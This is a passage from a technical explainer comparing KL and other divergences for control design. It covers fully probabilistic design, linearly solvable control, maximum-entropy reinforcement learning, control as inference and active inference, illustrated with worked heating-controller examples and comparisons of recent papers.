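| Difference in cost | r = ½ | KL | r = 2 |
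|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.005% | 0 |

When r is above 1, the controller gives zero probability to any action whose cost is high enough, but when r is below 1, such an action keeps a positive probability that falls slowly as its cost rises.

The optimum is harder to compute with a Tsallis divergence than with KL. The KL divergence of a whole season is the sum of the expected divergences of its days, so a designer can work backwards from the last day and find the exact optimum in one pass. Tsallis divergences don't add in this way, so the best setting for tonight depends on the divergence from every other day. For policy B, with independent days, the KL divergence over 180 days is 9.2 nats. The Tsallis divergence with r = 2 is 0.071 for one day and about 235,000 for the season, because each day multiplies one plus the divergence by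 1.071.

The paper proposes repeated backward passes, each using estimates from the previous pass in place of the terms that cause trouble. An earlier version claimed to prove that these passes converge to a solution. The current version withdraws that claim, though parts of the text still repeat it, and leaves open whether a solution even exists. Designers therefore cannot yet rely on this method.

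### Where the samples come from

Reverse KL averages over the agent's own behaviour, so the designer can estimate it by sampling from the running system, as Hafner and colleagues point out. The target can be a formula, and its values needn't sum to 1. The designer also needs the probability of each sampled outcome under the current policy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this probability by fitting a smooth density to the visited states, which becomes difficult when states have many dimensions.

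Forward KL is an average over the target distribution. If the target comes from recorded examples, those examples serve as the samples, and minimising forward KL is the same as fitting the policy's distribution to them by maximum likelihood. If the target is only a formula, the designer can weight each of the agent's own samples by τ/p. Under policy X, a hot day would count 49 times and a cold day half a time. But 74% of 30-day months would contain no hot days, and reweighting can't supply them, even though they make up about half of the target. On average, 100 days under X provide about as much information as four days sampled from the target, while 100 days under Y provide about as much as 69.

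*FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) shows the same difficulty in a problem with two low-cost regions, where the agent's bell-curve policy starts near the worse one. The exact reverse-KL gradient moves the policy deeper into the worse region, while the exact forward-KL gradient moves it towards the better one. But the forward gradient estimated from 1,024 of the policy's own samples pointed the right way in only 26.4% of batches. Doubling the spread of the sampling distribution and correcting the weights for the change raised this to 98.9%.

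Sanokowski and colleagues' full algorithm aims at a target between the current policy and the final one, and moves it closer to the current policy when a few samples carry too much weight. They compared it with REPPO, which is based on reverse KL. Their forward KL method scored 897.7 to REPPO's 891.0 on 22 simulated control tasks, and 33.2 to REPPO's 34.6 on four robot-walking tasks. On eight manipulation tasks, both succeeded about 95.6% of the time. REPPO also uses the slope of its learned value function, which their method avoids, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. Results in language models also depend on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), for instance, reports that reverse KL worked better for mathematics.

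Reweighting can also change less than it seems to. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator by comparing its probabilities for a group of 27 sampled outputs with a Boltzmann target over the same group. The paper reports 9.1% more diversity on average than the best earlier methods, and proves that a weighted sum of the log-ratios equals the forward KL within the group. However, an image type that never appears in the group adds nothing to that sum. The training loss also omits the weights used in the proof. It averages the log-ratios ln(τ/p) over the generator's own samples, which is close to the standard estimate of the reverse-KL gradient. The extra diversity may therefore come from matching a distribution, in either KL direction, instead of maximising a reward.

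The table matches common purposes with a divergence.

| Purpose | Choice | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out some outcomes entirely | Reverse KL | Some available policy must be able to avoid them |
| Keep every wanted outcome possible | Forward KL | Check the shares too, since they can still be tiny |
| Imitate recorded examples | Forward KL | The examples are samples from the target |
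| Match a formula using the agent's own behaviour | Reverse KL | Needs no samples from the target |
| Reach one goal state that is hard to find | Reverse KL with a spread-out target | Rewards variety in the states visited |
| Compare policies when both distributions may have zeros | Total variation, or α between 0 and 1 | Always finite |

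## Computing a policy: KL control and maximum-entropy control

After choosing a target and a divergence, the designer still has to find the policy. A boiler with two settings allows 2¹⁸⁰ sequences of settings over a 180-day season, or about 10⁵⁴, which is too many to compare. Reverse KL allows much faster methods, which rely on the same result. Suppose an agent can choose any distribution over a set of options and wants to minimise its average cost plus the KL divergence of its choice from a reference distribution. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) shows that the best choice is the reference distribution times exp(−cost), rescaled to add up to 1. If Z is the sum before rescaling, the minimum of average cost plus divergence is −ln Z.

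### Working backwards from the last day

Fully probabilistic design applies this rule to one day at a time, starting with the last. The options are the boiler settings, and the reference distribution is the target's action factor. The cost of a setting is the divergence that the agent should expect from that evening onwards. Write x for tonight's state, u for the setting and x′ for tomorrow's state. The recursion for day k is

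$$\omega_k(u,x)=\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,u)\left[\ln\frac{p(x'\mid x,u)}{\tau(x'\mid x,u)}-\ln\gamma_k(x')\right],$$

$$\gamma_{k-1}(x)=\sum_u \tau(u\mid x)\,e^{-\omega_k(u,x)},\qquad \pi_k(u\mid x)=\frac{\tau(u\mid x)\,e^{-\omega_k(u,x)}}{\gamma_{k-1}(x)}.$$

The quantity −ln γ is the smallest divergence the agent can expect over the remaining days, so γ is 1 after the last day. The optimal policy π is the ideal policy, reweighted by the exponential of minus the expected divergence ahead. (*Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* gives the same recursion but prints the wrong weight in the formula for ω. The average has to be over tomorrow's state.)

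Suppose the household has underfloor heating, which keeps a hot room hot for a long time. The target for each day is still (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and the action factor gives each setting a probability of 0.5. The first two rows of the table repeat the earlier numbers for a cold room.

| Tonight | Setting | Tomorrow (cold, comfortable, hot) | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Low | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.857 |
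| Cold | High | (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | 0.021 |
| Comfortable | Low | (0.15, 0.85, 0) | 0.116 |
| Comfortable | High | (0, 0.70, 0.30) | 0.362 |
| Hot | Low | (0, 0.30, 0.70) | 1.518 |
| Hot | High | (0, 0, 1) | 2.996 |

On the last evening there are no later evenings to consider, so ω equals the divergence in the table. The controller uses high on 70% of cold evenings (as before), 44% of comfortable ones and 19% of hot ones. The value of −ln γ is 0.354 for a cold room, 0.231 for a comfortable one and 2.005 for a hot one. A hot room is by far the worst to start from, because neither setting is likely to cool it.

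On the evening before, each setting's total is its own divergence plus the average of those three values over tomorrow's states. If the room is comfortable, the total for low is 0.116 + 0.15 × 0.354 + 0.85 × 0.231, or about 0.37 nats, and the total for high is 0.362 + 0.70 × 0.231 + 0.30 × 2.005, or about 1.13. The controller therefore uses high 32% of the time, compared with 44% in a comfortable room a day later. The smallest possible divergence for the two days together is 0.68 nats.

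Each extra day adds only six costs to compute, one for each combination of state and setting, so a whole season takes 1,080. Garrabé and Russo also point out that if every distribution is a bell curve and the target centres both states and actions on zero, the solution is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian regulator, a standard tool of control engineering that penalises squared errors and squared effort.

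### When the agent sets the transition probabilities

The recursion is exact but not linear, because it averages logarithms and then takes an exponential. Todorov made the problem linear by changing what the agent controls. The agent directly chooses the distribution over tomorrow's states, instead of choosing a boiler setting that leads to one.

The starting point is the passive dynamics p₀(x′|x), which describe how the system behaves without control. In each state the agent pays a state cost q(x), plus the KL divergence of its chosen distribution from the passive dynamics. Let v(x) be the smallest expected total cost from state x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of the state. The general rule then gives

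$$u^*(x'\mid x)\propto p_0(x'\mid x)\,z(x'),\qquad z(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p_0(x'\mid x)\,z(x').$$

The second equation is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Bellman equations normally contain a search over actions, but this one is a set of linear equations.

For example, suppose that with the boiler off, a cold room has a 0.1 probability of becoming comfortable each day. Each cold day costs 1, and the problem ends when the room becomes comfortable, a state with desirability 1. The cold room's desirability z satisfies z = e⁻¹(0.9z + 0.1), so z is 0.055 and the expected total cost is 2.90. The optimal controller raises the daily chance of becoming comfortable from 10% to 67%. As with Todorov's coin, raising it to 100% would add more control cost than it saved in cold days.

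Here too, the agent matches a target distribution exactly. The target weights each possible run of days by its probability under the passive dynamics times exp(−total state cost), and the agent can reproduce it because it may set any transition probability. A designer can therefore estimate z without a model, by averaging exp(−total state cost) over runs recorded with the boiler off.

Todorov tested the method's speed on a map of 190,914 internet routers, finding the shortest path from each one to a given destination. Solving the linear equations took about a fifth as long as dynamic programming, and rounding the answers down gave every path length correctly. He did not thoroughly compare the method with algorithms designed for shortest paths.

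The linear solution assumes that the agent can set transition probabilities directly. If a boiler's strongest setting warms a cold room on only 40% of days, the agent cannot achieve the optimal 67%. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) points out more generally that KL control yields an optimal process for the states but no obvious way to compute the controls that would produce it. KL control also fixes the control cost in advance as a divergence, which may be unrelated to the price of gas.

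Todorov handles an ordinary problem by converting it into a linear one. He chooses the linear problem's state costs and passive dynamics so that the transition probabilities of each original action have the same cost as the action itself. He then solves the linear problem and replaces each optimal distribution with the nearest one that an original action can produce. He tested this on a machine maintenance problem with 100 levels of wear and ten levels of repair spending. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the optimal policy, while a random policy cost 64% more. One maintenance problem is a limited test, and Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error.

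Even an agent that controls the transitions can't give any probability to one that is impossible under the passive dynamics. This is a sensible restriction, because it stops the agent from jumping straight to the goal. The Bellman equation is also no longer linear if the agent discounts future costs. In Todorov's continuous-time version, control acts through the same channels as random noise, and a given effort has a lower cost when the noise is greater. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extended the approach from KL to the Rényi family of divergences.

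### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Most agents can choose actions but not transition probabilities. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning keeps that restriction and still minimises a KL divergence. The target for a whole run combines the environment's true dynamics with the exponential of the reward r:

$$\tau(x_{0:T},u_{1:T})=\frac1Z\,p(x_0)\prod_{k=1}^{T}p(x_k\mid x_{k-1},u_k)\,e^{r(x_{k-1},u_k)}.$$

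The actual distribution has the same starting state and dynamics, but the policy π in place of the exponential of the reward. In the ratio p/τ, the starting state and the dynamics cancel. What remains is

$$D(p\,\|\,\tau)=\ln Z-\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big[r(x_{k-1},u_k)-\ln\pi(u_k\mid x_{k-1})\Big].$$

The average of −ln π is the entropy of the policy's actions, so minimising the divergence means maximising expected reward plus action entropy. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out this derivation along with the recursion that solves it:

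$$Q(x,u)=r(x,u)+\mathbb{E}\,V(x'),\qquad V(x)=\ln\sum_u e^{Q(x,u)},\qquad \pi(u\mid x)=e^{Q(x,u)-V(x)}.$$

Here Q is the value of taking an action and V is the value of a state. V is a "soft" maximum of the action values, because the largest Q dominates the sum when the differences between them are big. This is the recursion of fully probabilistic design when the target's dynamics equal the real ones and the action factor is exp(r). As with any Boltzmann target, dividing the reward by a lower temperature brings the solution closer to ordinary reward maximisation.

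The cancellation removes the probabilities of the dynamics from the objective, so an agent can learn from experience without modelling them. But the resulting objective does not reward variety in the outcomes themselves, whereas the divergence objective over outcomes does.

Suppose a climate unit has three settings, for a cold, comfortable or hot room. Each setting produces the intended result on 90% of days and each of the other two results on 5%. If the controller always chooses the comfortable setting, the distribution over cold, comfortable and hot days is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), which matches the household's target exactly. An agent that matches outcomes has no reason to vary its settings, because the weather already produces all the variation in the target.

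A maximum-entropy agent whose reward is ln τ for the resulting outcome aims for comfort on only 85% of days, because it also gets a bonus for using the other settings. The room ends up comfortable on 78% of days. If the manufacturer adds a second button that does the same as the cold setting, this agent aims for comfort on only 80% of days, while the outcome-matching agent ignores the new button.

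When each setting always produces its own distinct outcome, the settings and the outcomes have the same entropy, so the two objectives agree and both agents keep the room comfortable on 90% of days. In any noisier environment, a designer who cares how often each outcome occurs shouldn't expect a maximum-entropy method to match the target distribution.

### Conditioning on success

Control as inference leads to much the same equations by treating planning as probabilistic inference. The designer adds a yes-or-no variable to each step, which Levine calls an optimality variable, and sets its probability of being "yes" to exp(r). The rewards must not be positive, which the designer can ensure by subtracting a constant from all of them. The agent then infers which actions it would probably have taken, given that every optimality variable is "yes". Standard inference algorithms can compute this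 by passing information backwards from the last step.

*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (Imohiosen, Watson and Peters, 2020) traces the idea to Kárný's 1996 work on probabilistic control design. It also shows that active inference is a form of control as inference in which the cost depends on observations. Levine's list of earlier work includes KL control, Todorov's work on the duality between control and estimation, Marc Toussaint's methods for planning robot movements, and Brian Ziebart's work on maximum entropy.

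If the environment is deterministic, conditioning on success gives exactly the maximum-entropy policy. If chance plays a part, it goes wrong. The value of an action becomes

$$Q(x,u)=r(x,u)+\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{V(x')},$$

in which the average comes inside the logarithm. One very good possible outcome can dominate that average even if it is unlikely.

Suppose the controller can run the boiler as usual, for a reward of 0, or switch it off. With the boiler off, a mild night gives a reward of 3 for the gas saved, and any other night gives −1 because the room gets cold. The probability of a mild night is 0.1, so switching the boiler off has an average reward of −0.6, and a reward maximiser would never do it.

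| Method | Weight of safe action | Weight of gamble | Share of gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on success | e⁰ = 1 | 0.1e³ + 0.9e⁻¹ = 2.34 | 70% |
| Hold the dynamics fixed | e⁰ = 1 | e⁻⁰·⁶ = 0.549 | 35% |

Conditioning on success makes the agent gamble on 70% of nights, because success is evidence of good luck as well as of good choices. Among successful nights with the boiler off, 86% are mild, so the agent plans as if the chance of a mild night were 86%. Lowering the temperature parameter makes the agent gamble more often. Halving it, which doubles the effect of every reward, raises the share of gambles to 98%.

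Levine attributes the problem to an unrealistic assumption about what the agent can control. Conditioning changes the dynamics as well as the policy, so it gives the right answer for an agent that can alter the weather but is penalized for doing so. In the example, raising the chance of a mild night from 10% to 86% brings the average reward to 2.43, and subtracting the divergence of 1.58 nats leaves a net value of 0.85. Todorov's agent can change the dynamics, so the same equation is correct in his setting.

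The remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the policy change, which gives the objective and recursion of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. This is variational inference, which looks for the best approximation within a restricted family, here the distributions that some policy could produce. With this change, the agent gambles on 35% of nights. It still loses an average of 0.21 a night compared with the safe action, but that loss comes from the entropy bonus and disappears as the temperature falls. At half the temperature, the agent gambles on 23% of nights.

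### When the agent doesn't know the odds

The controller in that example is given the probability of a mild night, 0.1. A learning agent usually has to estimate such numbers, and O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that standard control as inference ignores how uncertain the estimates are. The method plans with average rewards, so it treats an action known to be mediocre the same as one the agent has never tried.

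Their simplest example has one unknown action. For the heater, suppose there are ten settings. Of the nine familiar settings, one has a reward of 1 and eight have 0.999. The tenth is new, and its reward is equally likely to be 2 or −2, but one trial will reveal which. Anyone who expects to use the heater for more than a few days should try the new setting at once.

The standard method gives the new setting its average value of 0. The agent tries it on 4% of evenings at a temperature of 1, and about once in 1,300 evenings at a temperature of 0.2. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure the effect of this as regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the best setting from the start. The best possible method has an average regret of 1.5. The standard method's regret grows in proportion to the number of settings, even at the best temperature for that method.

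Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, does much better, with a regret of 2. Before each episode, the agent randomly picks one version of the world, with chances matching the probability it assigns to each, and acts as if that version were true. The agent in the example therefore tries the new setting half the time until it knows the answer.

O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend K-learning, which has a regret of at most 2.2. It changes the standard method slightly by averaging exp(Q/temperature) over the agent's uncertainty about Q, instead of exponentiating the average. The new setting's share is 13% at a temperature of 1 and 89% at 0.2. In larger problems, K-learning approximates this with a bonus for each action in each state, which shrinks every time the agent tries that action there.

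Averaging exponentials also made the agent too optimistic about the weather. Such optimism is harmful when it applies to luck but useful when it applies to something the agent can learn. Trying the new setting gives the agent information it can use every evening afterwards, while gambling on a mild night teaches it nothing about the next one.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move right has a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. With 20 rows, random moves would succeed about once in a million episodes. The standard method's learning time grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while K-learning and Thompson sampling could still learn on large grids. The same pattern appeared when neural networks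 replaced the tables. However, DeepSea is designed so that undirected exploration does badly, and O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that control as inference can work extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty.

Several later papers build uncertainty into the inference. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) uses the probability that each action is optimal in its state, given the data so far. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) turns K-learning into a method that trains a policy directly. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a second yes-or-no variable to each step, which represents whether the agent is uncertain. The more likely it is that the agent is uncertain, the more the reward favours exploring what it doesn't know over doing the task. This also keeps the agent from relying on reward estimates based on little data.

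### What scales

The exact recursions compute a value for every state. To balance a pendulum, Garrabé and Russo divide its angle and speed into 50 bins each and the control into 20, which makes 50,000 combinations of state and action. A robot arm with six joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, so dividing these twelve variables into 50 bins each would give more than 10²⁰ states. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with a neural network that estimates them from samples.

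Maximum-entropy methods adapt easily to this. Levine shows that the standard policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them, only needs ln π subtracted from the reward at each step. Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic (SAC) come from the same objective. Sukhija and colleagues write that SAC and two of its successors, REDQ and DroQ, need less data than PPO, the most widely used alternative, and have worked in real-world learning. They also report that these methods often fail when rewards are rare, as one would expect from the DeepSea results.

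Adding an information bonus to SAC changes the policy's target to exp(Q/temperature + information gain), which the paper relates to K-learning. Together, this bonus and SAC's action-entropy bonus cover the entropy of the next state, the reward and the action, so the objective again includes some of the spread in outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, noise in the environment adds only a constant, so the agent in effect gains only from its own uncertainty. The paper's simulated humanoid learned from camera images, a problem much too large for a tabular method.

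The 2026 comparison by Sanokowski and colleagues is further evidence that KL-based policy updates work on difficult control problems, although its targets were distributions over actions. Language model developers use a similar objective that replaces the plain entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

Matching a distribution over outcomes is harder to scale. The policy network gives the probability of each action directly, but the agent has to estimate the probability of each outcome, as in Agarwal and colleagues' method, and these estimates go out of date whenever the policy changes.

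## Active inference: acting to match a preference distribution

The methods in the previous section let the controller read the state of the room before it chooses a setting. Active inference is a planning method for agents that have to infer the state from observations. The agent scores each plan by how closely its predicted results match the target, called the preference distribution, and by how much the agent would learn. Neuroscientists use the theory to explain homeostasis, a body's ability to keep quantities such as blood sugar within a preferred range. Gottwald and Braun explain that the usual account has a single target value for each quantity, and that active inference replaces this value with a distribution that gives desired sensations a high probability.

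The agent predicts with a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden states follow from actions and what observations they produce. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, write it as

$$p(y,x,u,\theta)=p(x_0)\,p(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)\,p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},u_t,\theta)\,p(u_t),$$

where x stands for states, y for observations, u for actions and θ for unknown facts about the world. Active inference papers often use "policy" for a fixed sequence of actions. Nuijten and colleagues call such a sequence a plan, to distinguish it from a rule that responds to the current state.

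### How an agent scores a plan

The score of a plan is its expected free energy, G, and lower is better:

$$G(u)=\underbrace{D\big(p(x|u)\,\|\,\tau(x)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H\big(p(y|x,\theta)\big)}_{\text{ambiguity}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D\big(p(\theta|x,y)\,\|\,p(\theta|x)\big)}_{\text{novelty}}.$$

Risk is the reverse KL divergence between the states the agent predicts under the plan and the states it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations once the state is known, so it is high when the agent's sensors are noisy. Novelty is how much the agent would learn about θ from the observations. For example, if the heating controller assigns equal probability to two gas tariffs and a display would show which one applies, reading the display has a novelty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

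Only risk contains the target τ. The other two terms would have the same values if the household wanted a freezing house.

Suppose the controller can heat the room with a fan or with radiators, and a light should show green when the room is comfortable and red when it isn't. With the fan, 5% of days would be cold, 90% comfortable and 5% hot, which is exactly the distribution the household prefers, but the fan's motor would interfere with the light and make it show red or green at random. With the radiators, 27% of days would be cold and 73% comfortable, and the light would always be accurate. The controller has nothing to learn about θ, so novelty is zero.

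| | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Radiators | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

An agent that minimises the divergence over states chooses the fan, and the household gets nine cold days in a 180-day season. An agent that minimises expected free energy chooses the radiators, and the household gets about 49, even though the people in the house don't need the light to know whether they are cold.

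The ambiguity term penalizes the agent even when more information would change nothing. A defender of active inference could reply that a controller with a useless sensor will eventually make mistakes. That is a good reason to keep the sensor working, but the predicted states already include the effects of any mistakes the model predicts, and the ambiguity term adds a separate penalty on top of them.

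### Preferences over observations

Many versions of active inference define the preference distribution over observations instead of states. Leaving out novelty, the score is then

$$G=-\mathbb{E}\ln\tau(y)-I(x;y)=D\big(p(y)\,\|\,\tau(y)\big)+\mathbb{E}\,H\big(p(y|x)\big).$$

The middle expression is the evidence objective minus the mutual information between states and observations, which active inference researchers call expected information gain. The plain divergence over readings is 0 for policy A whether the thermometer works or shows random values. The expected free energy corrects this weakness, since it is 0.05 nats for the working thermometer and 0.39 nats for the random one.

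Gottwald and Braun see a difficulty: two actions can lead to exactly the same distribution of observations, yet the agent may strongly prefer one because of how the observations depend on hidden states. Someone who specified the preferred frequencies of observations and expected the agent to care only about those would get behaviour that the frequencies don't explain.

If the agent observes the state directly, ambiguity is zero and only risk and novelty remain. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that active inference is then equivalent to KL control and to state marginal matching, the method Lee and colleagues used to let an agent practise before its task is known.

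### Where the goal enters the model

Millidge and colleagues regard how a goal enters the probability model as the main difference between active inference and control as inference. Control as inference keeps the model of the world unbiased and conditions on a separate success variable. Active inference replaces part of the model itself with the agent's preferences, expressed as a prior over observations. The agent then predicts that it will observe what it prefers, and acts to make that prediction come true.

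Millidge and colleagues show that the active inference objective contains an information-gain term that the control as inference objective lacks. An agent using control as inference therefore explores only by varying its actions at random, although if its sensors are imperfect, it does avoid states that give ambiguous observations.

The biased model has a drawback: it uses one distribution to represent both what the agent wants to observe and how observations depend on states. Control as inference represents these separately. In the comparison by Millidge and colleagues, active inference has one fewer free component because the goal replaces an accurate description of the observations. A controller whose only model predicts comfort can't forecast what will happen if the boiler breaks. In practice, programmers usually also keep an unbiased model for forecasting and use the preferences only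 to score its forecasts.

Nuijten and colleagues try to restore a single process of inference. They multiply the generative model by the preference distribution and by three "epistemic priors", which favour plans with varied states, states with clear observations, and observations that teach the agent about θ. Minimising the divergence from this product turns out to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,G(u)+\mathbb{E}\ln\frac{q(y,x,u,\theta)}{p(y,x,u,\theta)},$$

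where q is the agent's joint forecast of observations, states, plans and facts. They call the second term complexity, and it is a penalty for forecasts that depart from the generative model.

A penalty still allows the forecast to depart somewhat from the model's prediction. If ambiguity and novelty are left out, the forecast of states that minimises the sum for a given plan is proportional to the square root of p(x|u)τ(x), which lies between what the model predicts and what the agent prefers. For the radiators, the model predicts 27% cold days and the minimising forecast has 13%. A household that asked this controller about the coming season would be told to expect 23 cold days but would have 49. A designer can avoid this by making the forecast match the model's prediction, but then the agent is back to forecasting first and scoring afterwards.

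### When active inference maximises reward

*Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser. The preference distribution must be a Boltzmann distribution whose temperature approaches zero. The reward term in the score then grows without limit while the entropy and information terms stay the same size, so those terms only break ties between plans with equal reward. Even then, the usual method of scoring fixed plans guarantees the best action only for a horizon of one step. Sophisticated inference, a recursive version in which the agent works out what it would believe and do after each possible observation, gives the best action for any finite horizon.

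The heater example shows how this works at ordinary temperatures. If the household exaggerates and asks for comfort on 99% of days, with the rest split equally between cold and hot, the expected free energy is 0.84 nats for the fan and 0.85 for the radiators, so the agent now chooses the fan. At 98% it would still choose the radiators. The formula gives a nat of information the same weight as a nat of preference, so a designer who thinks the agent seeks too much information has to overstate the household's preference for comfort or add a weight that isn't part of the theory.

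### Why fixed plans undervalue information

Suppose the controller must decide tonight whether to open a heating circuit, and tomorrow is equally likely to be mild or frosty. A mild day needs the low setting and a frosty day the high one. The plans "open, then low" and "open, then high" each fail half the time, so both score badly. A controller that opens the circuit and then chooses the setting once it sees the weather never fails, but a fixed plan can't represent that choice. Nuijten and colleagues avoid this problem by inferring a joint distribution over states and actions, from which they can determine what the agent should do in each state.

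They tested this in three environments. Their main comparisons were with the same inference without epistemic priors, which amounts to KL control, and with a version that corrects KL control's optimism about chance. In a small T-shaped maze, one of two arms contains a reward and a cue shows which. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. The two without them never visited it and succeeded about half the time. (The printed formula for the tested objective omits the ambiguity prior, although the text describes the full set.)

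The second maze has random transitions. The agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1. To get the larger reward, it must check a cue and then respond to where the random transitions have put it. It loses 1 if it chooses the wrong goal.

| Method | Visits the cue | Reaches the right goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inference with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
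| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | 66% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Joint inference corrected for optimism | 0% | 17% | 0.18 |
| KL control | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |

These results support the criticism of fixed plans, but they are weaker evidence that an agent needs an information bonus. In the joint-inference methods, a planned action can depend on the agent's location but not on what the agent will have learned from the cue, so without a bonus the agent assigns no value to visiting it. With the bonus, the agent visits the cue and then replans using what it learned. A reward maximiser that planned over its own future beliefs would visit the cue without a bonus, because the visit raises its expected reward from 0.33 to 1. Nuijten and colleagues did not include such an agent.

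Their third test used a larger grid in which the agent sees only the squares around it and has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent with epistemic priors and the one that only corrected for optimism each succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes, compared with 4% for KL control. The drive to seek information added nothing because the key and door come into view as the agent moves. The test still shows that the method can run on a problem too large for the standard active inference software, which has to list every state and observation.

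### The dispute over the objective

Critics doubt, for various reasons, that expected free energy (G) is the right quantity to minimise. Gottwald and Braun object that it doesn't follow from the principle meant to justify it. In ordinary variational inference, an agent adjusts its beliefs to fit a fixed reference, such as a model combined with the data. Active inference needs a reference that also includes the desired distribution, and researchers have added it in different ways. Some multiply the model by the desired distribution, which makes the method a special case of control as inference. The more popular approach gives each action a prior probability proportional to exp(−G). But G depends on the agent's current beliefs, so the reference changes as the agent fits its beliefs to it.

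Programmers usually ignore this dependence and let perception and action minimise different quantities. Gottwald and Braun accept this as a design choice but deny that it is a single process of inference. In their simulated grid worlds, the versions behaved very differently, and a common simplification, treating successive states as independent, could prevent an agent from reaching its goal even in very simple tasks. Nuijten and colleagues' epistemic priors don't remove the difficulty, because they too depend on the beliefs that the agent is still adjusting.

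Gottwald and Braun also ask whether preferences should be stated as a desired distribution at all, since control as inference works without one. An agent could take the distribution literally by drawing a goal from it and planning to reach that goal. It would aim for a hot room on 5% of days even if the boiler could hardly ever produce one, because it draws goals without considering what is achievable. Any better method has to combine desirability with achievability, and the distribution alone doesn't specify how.

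Hafner and colleagues, whose framework descends from active inference, write in an appendix that active inference agents seek the inputs that are most probable under their model, whereas a divergence minimiser seeks inputs whose distribution matches the model's. This is the difference between the evidence and divergence objectives, but it only partly applies to active inference, because the information-gain term restores some of the variety in the inputs.

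*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* criticizes the derivation of the usual formula for expected free energy, which relies on two approximations. One treats beliefs about states as unaffected by the observations, and the other builds the model's joint distribution from those beliefs and the preferred observations. Together, they make states and observations independent, so the mutual information between them, the term that is supposed to make the agent explore, would be zero. Without the approximations, the expected free energy is the divergence over states plus the entropy of the observations.

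The competing formulas rank the fan and the radiators differently. The third row is based on the assumption that the household prefers the light to be green on 90% of days.

| Quantity to minimise | Fan | Radiators | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence over states | 0 | 0.30 | Fan |
| Divergence over states + ambiguity | 0.69 | 0.30 | Radiators |
| Divergence over observations + ambiguity | 1.20 | 0.12 | Radiators |
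| Divergence over states + entropy of observations | 0.69 | 0.89 | Fan |

The radiators score better in the third row than in the second because the light gives the same signal for cold and hot, so the agent doesn't observe that all of the radiators' bad days are cold.

The paper proposes dropping expected free energy and minimising one KL divergence for both perception and action. Standard algorithms then guarantee that no update raises the objective. Experiments would be needed to show whether leaving out the entropy term helps or harms an agent, and the paper includes none.

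It also suggests saving computation by planning with the forward KL, averaged over the preferred states. This doesn't work for the underfloor heating from the previous section, where the low setting never turns a cold room hot overnight and the high setting never turns a comfortable room cold. The suggested formula draws each day's state independently from the target, so it gives both changes some probability. Every plan therefore has an infinite forward KL, and the controller can't rank them.

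### Active inference and reinforcement learning

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write that active inference has had little effect on practical reinforcement learning for most of its history, and that earlier attempts to apply it mostly rediscovered familiar exploration bonuses such as information gain. They combine active inference with distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of its future total reward instead of the average. Their agent also learns to group similar states and doesn't need a model of how one state leads to the next. They report substantial improvements over existing distributional methods on a broad range of small tabular problems and continuous control tasks.

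We can infer little from the improvements about expected free energy as this section has defined it, because Akgül and colleagues derive a simpler objective. They treat the preference distribution as an intervention that replaces the agent's predicted observations. This removes the statistical link between observations and hidden states, and with it the information-gain term. The remaining terms are one for learning an accurate model, the expected log-probability of future observations under the preferences, and the entropy of the agent's actions. They describe the last two as maximum-entropy policy search, which, as we saw with the climate unit, doesn't generally match the preferred frequencies of outcomes. The improvement more likely comes from how the method groups states than from how it specifies goals.

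### Proposals for alignment

Some active inference researchers hope to use the theory to align AI systems with people. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose that an artificial agent should learn a model of the world that includes other agents' models, and so their preferences. To illustrate, they sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which a robot acts cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others. The paper is a roadmap, and no experiment has tested the sketch.

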